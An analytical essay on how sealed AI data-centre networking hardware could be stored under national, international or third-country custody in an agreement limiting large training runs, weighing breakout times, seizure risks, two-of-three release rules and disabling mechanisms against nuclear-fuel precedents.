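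The owner's workforce may matter more than the choice of custodian. If two sides opened identical stores on the same day, a side with 500 practised technicians and a modern two-layer network could finish reinstallation and testing about nine weeks before a side with 200 and an older design. An agreement that equalised only the distance to the warehouse would leave this gap in place.

### From retrieval time to warning time

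A state also has to train the model. Patel and Nishball estimated that 100,000 H100s could perform about 6 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. If the forbidden model needs a run of that length, a state that forces open its own store has a breakout time of 109 days in the low case and 175 in the high case. If inspectors came monthly and had no live alarm, other states could lose up to 30 days of warning, far more than the four days they would gain by moving the store abroad.

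But the training time depends on what the agreement forbids. The same cluster performs 6 × 10²⁴ operations a day, so it would reach the limit in MIRI's draft, 10²⁴, in about four hours. A state would then breach the agreement almost as soon as it started the cluster, and nearly all the warning would have to come from the time it takes to retrieve the hardware. Custody therefore matters most when the agreement's limit is strict, and adds comparatively little if the only dangerous runs take months.

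The owner could also start training on the first 20,000 accelerators while technicians reconnected the rest. Reconnecting those 20,000 would take about a fifth of the labour, or one day of reinstallation in the low case and eight in the high case. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a cluster of about that size, though with older chips, in 90 to 100 days.

A determined state would find even 71 days of work worthwhile. The networking limits proposed in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* aim to make large training runs take about 100 times as long, so a 100-day run would take about 27 years.

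### Buying the parts elsewhere

If a state bought a second set of parts, it would not have to wait for permission, transport from the store or customs. It would need only the time to buy the parts, plus the 8 to 71 days for reinstallation and testing. If it had bought the parts in advance and hidden them nearby, it would need only those 8 to 71 days.

A large state could afford the transceivers. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the cost at about $1,000 each, according to Fierce Network, so 600,000 would cost about $600 million. Patel and Nishball put the cost of the servers in a cluster of this size at more than $4 billion. Supply could be a bigger obstacle. ICT Today (2026) warns that transceiver shortages can delay an installation or force a redesign. An order for several hundred thousand would also be hard to hide if inspectors could see the manufacturers' sales records.

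Operators try to build networks that are easy to repair with other suppliers' parts, which also makes sealed parts easier to replace. Mogul and Wilkes recommend designs that accept compatible equipment from several vendors. Patel and Nishball found that networks built on Broadcom's switch chips could use ordinary transceivers from any maker, while NVIDIA's networks might accept only NVIDIA transceivers. Data centres also keep spare parts on site for repairs, and an agreement would need to count those too.

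Inspectors who missed the purchase might not notice the installation. *If Anyone Builds It* expects governments to locate the largest data centres within days or weeks from their size and power use. Those signs would help little here, because the accelerators' location would already be known and a building that serves users draws a lot of power whether or not somebody has reconnected its network.

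### Damage and ageing in storage

Storage itself should do the hardware little harm. NVIDIA rates its switches for storage at −40 to 70°C, and one of its 800-gigabit transceivers at up to 85°C, according to NVIDIA's *MMS4X00-NM-T 800G Twin-port OSFP to 2x400G Single Mode 500m*. Both need protection from condensation. Dust, careless handling and sabotage by whoever holds the hardware are more likely problems. If 1 per cent of the transceivers failed in storage, the owner would need 4,000 to 6,000 spares, and obtaining them might take longer than the rest of the work. The parties could reduce this risk by testing a sample every year in front of inspectors and by storing sealed spares with the main stock.

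Ageing is harder to deal with. Lockwood cites an analysis in which the value of a GPU's computing falls by 70 to 80 per cent in two years. Meta's *Physical Network Design at Scale* (2026) puts the interval between new generations of accelerators at 12 to 24 months. After a three-year pause, the data centre might contain chips that the stored switches were never designed to connect. The owner could still use the old switches at lower speed, but retrieval might then include a redesign. Mogul and Wilkes warn that replacing one component with a much newer one can lead to a series of other changes, such as new network cards, faster ports and different cables.

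That redesign would once have taken months. Meta now uses software that does the initial layout of devices and fibre in days and prints installation instructions for each rack. A government could run such software during the pause. New fibre would take longer, since it takes so long to order that Meta starts physical design 12 to 18 months before a network carries traffic. If the agreement also required destroying the fibre, replacing it could easily become the longest stage, though removing it would disrupt the machines still serving users.

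### Networks built into the rack

In the example, the connections inside each rack are not sealed. NVIDIA's current racks join 72 GPUs with more than 5,000 copper cables (Shainer, *Gearing Up for the Gigawatt Data Center Age*), and an agreement would have to permit groups of that size for serving large models. If later racks joined several hundred or several thousand chips in the same way, much of the training network would be built into the racks. Inspectors could then seal the network only by sealing the accelerators too, which would make the sealed hardware much heavier and end the income from the accelerators.

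Switches with built-in optics have a smaller effect. Each one replaces 64 transceivers, according to Shainer (2025). NVIDIA says the cloud company Lambda has since put the first large deployment into service. In the two-layer example, 300,000 of the 400,000 transceivers are in switches and would no longer be needed, though technicians would still have to clean and connect the fibres. NVIDIA advertises a start-up 1.3 times as fast. If reinstallation and testing sped up by the same factor, they would take about 6 days instead of 8, or about 55 instead of 71. Switches are also becoming denser. One of NVIDIA's newer models weighs 33 kilograms and has twice the capacity of those in the example, so half as many would be needed and their total weight would fall from 110 tonnes to 77.

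How the parties pack the equipment could affect the delay more than any of this. ICT Today describes how installers can assemble, cable and test a whole cabinet elsewhere, then roll it into place and connect it to the building's main fibre. If the owner stored its switches in complete cabinets with the transceivers still plugged in, it would avoid much of the labour in the table. An agreement could instead require technicians to remove every transceiver and pack it separately from the switches. The owner would then face weeks of work wherever the equipment was stored, even if it overpowered the guards. It would also face that delay if its rival cheated first.

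## Which arrangement best resists seizure without trapping the hardware?

Any safeguard against seizing the hardware can also keep its owner from recovering it. National custody almost never traps the hardware, but the owner can seize it at any time. Leaving all of it with one foreign host makes it harder for the owner to seize, but the host could refuse to return it. Three hosts, any two of which could release the hardware together, would probably resist seizure better than one and be less likely to trap the hardware, though the advantage would be smaller if a single crisis could sway all three.

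The two goals conflicted at Eurodif, a company that enriched uranium in France and supplied the countries that had helped pay for its plant. An expert group counted Eurodif a success in the IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005) because the partners received enriched uranium without getting the technology or a plant they could take over. Iran had bought 10 per cent of the company under the Shah. According to the Stimson Center, the Europeans went back on the deal after the 1979 revolution, and Iran waited more than a decade for financial compensation. Iran had no way to collect what it had paid for because the arrangement kept it away from the machinery.

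### Who could take the hardware

The entries below are judgements based on the precedents and calculations so far. The international store is assumed to stand on the owner's soil.

| Custody | Possible taker | What the taker gains | Visibility | Most credible answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National | Owner | A working cluster within days or weeks | Immediate with a live alarm, otherwise up to a month late | The rival reopens its own store |
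| International | Owner, as host | The same, after overpowering the guards | Immediate | The custodian releases the rival's hardware |
| International | Staff, or governments behind them | Power to delay a release | Low, since it can look like a legal dispute | A deadline, after which another official decides |
| Third-country | Host | Leverage, or money from resale | High for a raid, low for a delay | Loss of a deposit, trade penalties |
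| Third-country | Owner, by force or with the host's help | A working cluster | High for a raid, low for a quiet handover unless monitors are watching | Another host releases the rival's hardware |
| Any | Outside attacker | Usually only the owner's loss | High, though the attacker may be unknown | Repair from spares, retaliation if the attacker is known |

A host has less to gain from seizing switches than from seizing a uranium plant. The IAEA's expert group worried that a host might expel the foreign staff, leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty and run a shared plant on its own, which would give it a source of bomb material. A host without a large stock of accelerators could only sell seized switches or bargain with them.

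At $1,000 each, 400,000 transceivers would cost $400 million new, and stolen ones with registered serial numbers would sell for much less. That is a small gain for a government that would lose trade and reputation by seizing them. Using the hardware to bargain with its owner seems more tempting, especially late in the agreement's life. While the agreement holds, the owner is barred from using the switches for large training runs, so a threat to keep them does it little harm. The threat becomes serious when the agreement is failing and the owner thinks its rival has a head start, and even a host that had behaved well for years might be tempted to make it then.

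Harack, Trager and colleagues are less worried about neutral hosts. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, they propose neutral data centres where rivals could check each other's computations, and they think hosting one would give a country little diplomatic or military power. If several countries had one, no host could win concessions by threatening to close its own. This argument only partly applies to a hardware store, because an owner can run a check in another data centre but cannot replace its missing switches from another warehouse unless it has stored duplicates there.

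There may also be less reason to seize networking gear, or to seal it in the first place, if methods for training models across continents at ordinary internet speeds keep improving. Startups have already used such methods to train models of up to 10 billion parameters, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Those models are still small next to DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion.

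If an owner cheats, another state can respond by reopening its own store. This does not work against a host, which has no hardware of its own in storage. If a host seized the hardware, the owner would need a deposit it could claim or more hardware in another country. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recommend that rivals tell each other clearly how they would escalate. A custody agreement could do this by listing the response to each kind of seizure, from a missed deadline to an armed raid.

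The arrangement would also have to specify when a raid is lawful. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists seizing chip clusters among the measures a party may take against a violator. If the same rule covered stored switches, a government could raid its rival's warehouse and call it enforcement. Sealed hardware should probably be exempt, since nobody can train a model with it while it stays in its crates.

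### Equal shares or complementary parts

The parties could store an equal share of the hardware in each of several countries, much as the 1946 planners wanted to spread similar plants among countries. Or they could store different parts in different countries, so that no single store held a usable network.

Suppose three stores each hold a third of the network for 100,000 H100s. If one host refuses to return its share, the owner can still reconnect about 67,000 chips. But anyone who seizes one store on the owner's behalf can connect about 33,000, which could perform 2 × 10²⁴ operations a day and pass the training limit in MIRI's draft in about 12 hours. Equal shares therefore protect the owner if one host refuses, but do very little to enforce a strict limit. They help more if only very large runs are dangerous, because a run that takes 100 days on the full cluster would take about 300 on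 a third of it.

With complementary storage, one country might hold the switches, a second the transceivers and a third the small circuit boards or start-up codes that the switches need. A thief who emptied one warehouse could not build a network from its contents alone. But any one host could block a lawful retrieval. A thief might also buy the missing part. Many companies make transceivers, so storing them apart from the switches would do little more than delay the thief while they bought replacements.

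Pairing components would make it harder to substitute new ones. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes components that compare identifiers and do not work in unfamiliar combinations. The paper is about AI chips and the systems around them, but makers could perhaps pair a switch with its control board in the same way, so that a newly bought board would not work in an old switch.

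Urenco, the British, Dutch and German uranium enrichment company, is a rough precedent for dividing custody among countries. The IAEA's expert group thought that sharing expertise among countries, with close oversight of technology and staff, could make it extremely difficult for one partner to break out alone. But Urenco's partners had a business to run together, and three countries with a warehouse each would have much less reason to keep cooperating.

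### The odds with three stores

A simple calculation shows what the parties would be trading. Suppose that each store honours a lawful request with probability 0.9, that somebody wrongly opens it with probability 0.1, and that the stores behave independently. If the owner needs all three:

- lawful release: 0.9³ ≈ 0.73
- wrongful opening: 0.1³ = 0.001

If any two of the three are enough:

- lawful release: 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 ≈ 0.97
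- wrongful opening: 0.1³ + 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.028

Requiring all three stores cuts the risk of wrongful opening a hundredfold compared with a single store, but the owner fails to recover a working network more than a quarter of the time. The two-of-three rule has a lower risk of both wrongful opening and failed recovery than a single store.

The three stores probably wouldn't fail independently, though. A government strong enough to frighten one host may be able to frighten them all. An alliance's sanctions could bind several hosts at once, and one software flaw could open the electronic locks at all three stores. To see how much this matters, suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of an event that makes all three hosts refuse a lawful request, and a 5 per cent chance of one that wrongly opens all three stores. Assume also that the remaining risks are independent and that each store alone is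 as reliable as before.

| Rule | Lawful release, independent | Wrongful opening, independent | Lawful release, shared events | Wrongful opening, shared events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One store | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| All three | 0.73 | 0.001 | 0.81 | 0.050 |
| Any two of three | 0.97 | 0.028 | 0.94 | 0.058 |

Shared events make it fifty times as likely that all three stores will be wrongly opened. Requiring the third store then adds almost no security but still considerably reduces reliability for the owner. These inputs are invented, and a real estimate would need to specify whether the 10 per cent chance is per year or per decade. But if the parties suspect that their hosts would act together in a crisis, the case for requiring every store is weak.

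A two-of-three rule for physical goods requires duplicates. If a network needs switches, transceivers and control boards, the first store could hold switches and transceivers, the second transceivers and boards, and the third boards and switches. Any two stores then have the parts for a complete network, but no single store does. The parties have to pay for two full sets, and if all three stores open, the owner has enough parts for two networks.

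Codes are much easier to divide. Secret sharing, a cryptographic method, lets any two of three holders reconstruct a code, while one holder alone learns nothing about it. Harack and colleagues suggest this method for distributing the power to license AI chips.

The choice of hosts would matter as much as the voting rule. One host close to the United States, one close to China and one neutral would be less likely to act together than three American allies. But in a dispute between the two owners, the neutral host would have the deciding vote, and both owners would put pressure on it.

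### Rules for releasing the hardware

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give the most detailed account of how states might share control over AI hardware. They discuss chips with a built-in processor that enforces agreed rules, and most of the problems with controlling who can change those rules also apply to controlling who can open a warehouse of sealed hardware.

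In their basic scheme, every member of a small group of major states or blocs must sign each change. A store could likewise require both American and Chinese consent to release hardware. This works until the agreement collapses and neither country has a reason to release the other's hardware. Accidents can also block a release. Harack and colleagues point out that if a licence needs five keys kept in five places, destroying any one of them prevents all future licences.

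A majority vote means no single party has a veto, but Aarne and Petrie expect a major state to demand enough votes to block decisions alone. With only three voters, two can outvote the third. Developing countries in the plutonium storage talks similarly feared that others would control the conditions for release.

A fixed expiry date takes effect without anyone's approval. In Aarne and Petrie's scheme, each set of rules lapses after, for example, three months, and the chips lock unless the states have signed a new one. A majority can extend the old rules, so that one state can't use its refusal to sign as leverage over the rest. For a store of sealed hardware, the parties must decide whether the seals come off if they fail to renew. If the seals come off, either government can end the agreement by doing nothing, and both will prepare for the date. If the hardware stays sealed, the country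 with better equipment outside the store has a reason to let the talks fail. Short extensions by majority would reduce either problem, but they would have to be few, because repeated extensions would in effect remove the deadline.

Aarne and Petrie also consider a fallback in which chips with expired rules keep working for limited purposes, though they think it would be hard to build into early versions. A store could easily do something similar by releasing a small, fixed share of the hardware when talks fail. But equipment for even 1,000 H100s could support a training run that passed the limit in MIRI's draft in about 17 days, so a strict agreement could allow only a very small release.

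Release on withdrawal gives the owner the most certainty. The owner announces that it is leaving, waits out a notice period and collects its hardware. Under that rule, storage only delays the owner's access, and a cautious government might give notice every year just in case. MIRI's draft instead requires a departing state to surrender or disable its chips. The drafters also mention stronger measures that they left out, including giving each country a switch to permanently shut down the other's clusters, and moving hardware to third countries that could confiscate or destroy it if a party withdrew. These measures would discourage states from withdrawing but also from joining, since a government may want to leave because its rival has cheated.

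A compromise would be to release both countries' hardware on the same day, at the end of the notice period. The country that left would then get its hardware back no earlier than the other, although one side might still reinstall its network weeks sooner.

Secret releases are a separate danger. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that publicly signs stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for its own chips. They suggest a device that numbers every signature so that two conflicting ones cannot exist. A custodian could also number its release orders and send each one to both governments before releasing the hardware.

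*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests chips that can begin a frontier training run only with signatures from several parties. This would give some protection even if a storage site failed to secure them, but manufacturers would have to build the necessary features into new chips.

### Disabling seized hardware

A host state would have much less reason to seize hardware if doing so ruined it. In 2006 Geoffrey Forden, then at MIT, and John Thomson, a former British diplomat, expanded on a proposal for an international consortium to run an enrichment plant at Natanz. They suggested advanced centrifuges that would break if Iran took over the plant and modified it to make weapons-grade uranium. Operators normally leave the rotors spinning. Lewis (2006), in *Forden and Thomson in JIR*, explains that stopping a rotor for the modification might destroy a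 bearing that is extremely difficult to make, or smash the rotor into its casing. Iran would then have needed years of development work to use the machines. Thomson also argued that international staff on the site would make expropriation harder. The consortium never came about, so the mechanism was never tested.

Switches stored in a crate have no power, but *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes a protective enclosure that needs no battery. Its physical structure supplies an encryption key, so breaking the enclosure destroys the key. Technicians could remove the switches' start-up software and seal it inside such an enclosure. A thief who cut it open would then have switches that could not start.

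Other mechanisms act after the hardware has been taken. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that stop working if they cannot confirm that they are near trusted landmarks. The same feature in a switch would hinder a host that wanted to sell the switch abroad, but it would not stop an owner that took its switches back to the declared data centre they came from. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) would put thousands of independent security blocks in each accelerator, presumably so that an attacker would have to defeat more than one.

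Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found kill switches in four. But the proposals concern AI chips, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that new hardware typically takes years to design and manufacture. So an agreement signed soon would have to rely on cruder methods, such as removing a part or giving the guards a way to destroy the network switches.

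Somebody must decide when to destroy the hardware. Harack and colleagues suggest that each side might reserve the right to wipe or destroy the equipment in a neutral data centre, because an attacker could otherwise steal secrets from it. That reason is weaker for a warehouse of switches, which contains few secrets, and the same right would let China or the United States destroy the other's equipment on a pretext. Under mutually assured compute destruction, by contrast, the owner is expected to destroy its own chips.

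Reversible disabling seems better. The parties could divide backup copies of the switches' start-up software among three hosts, any two of which could restore the switches after an attack or a false alarm. The transceivers would still be usable, since they have little in them to lock. Disabling would also be a weak defence against an owner country that makes the equipment. The United States could order NVIDIA to write new start-up software for its switches, and China could do the same with Huawei. Disabling is more useful against a host or an outside attacker.

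### When each arrangement would be the better choice

National custody makes the most sense for an agreement that its members expect to be short or fragile, since each government still has its hardware if the agreement collapses. It is safe only if inspectors have a live alarm, the forbidden training runs take months, and the two countries can restore their networks at about the same speed. A government would choose national custody if it feared losing its hardware more than it feared the other country suddenly unsealing its own.

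International custody is stronger when several countries own hardware and want one set of release rules. Storing the hardware on the owner's soil would keep lawful retrieval fairly quick, and a cheating owner would still have to get past foreign guards. The owners would have to accept the international body's staff as impartial and agree on release criteria that one official could apply by a deadline. If the United States and China each insisted on a veto over that official, they would get the delays of an international body without its main advantage.

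The case for third-country custody is strongest under a long agreement with a strict limit, when most of the warning has to come from the store. Harack and colleagues see placing computing power abroad as a way for a state to commit itself, because it would lose that computing power if it left the agreement. They suggest that rivals increase the amount gradually and in step. With switches, the two countries could send older models first and see how the hosts behaved before sending anything they would badly miss. The hosts would need to be independent enough of one another for a two-of-three rule to be worthwhile.

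A strict limit also makes hidden hardware more dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as the limit falls, the search for undeclared facilities will fail before the other parts of enforcement. Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could exceed the limit in MIRI's draft in under two days, and no arrangement for the declared switches would slow it down.

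For the United States and China, a mixture may be easier to accept than any of the three arrangements alone. Each would keep most of its switches at home under seal, while three other countries held the control boards or start-up codes. To get its network back, an owner would have to persuade two of those hosts to return a small shipment of boards or send a code. No single host could trap the hardware, and none would have anything worth selling. But each owner would have its switches within reach for years, along with the engineers who designed them, so the mixture would delay a cheating owner only until those engineers replaced the missing part.
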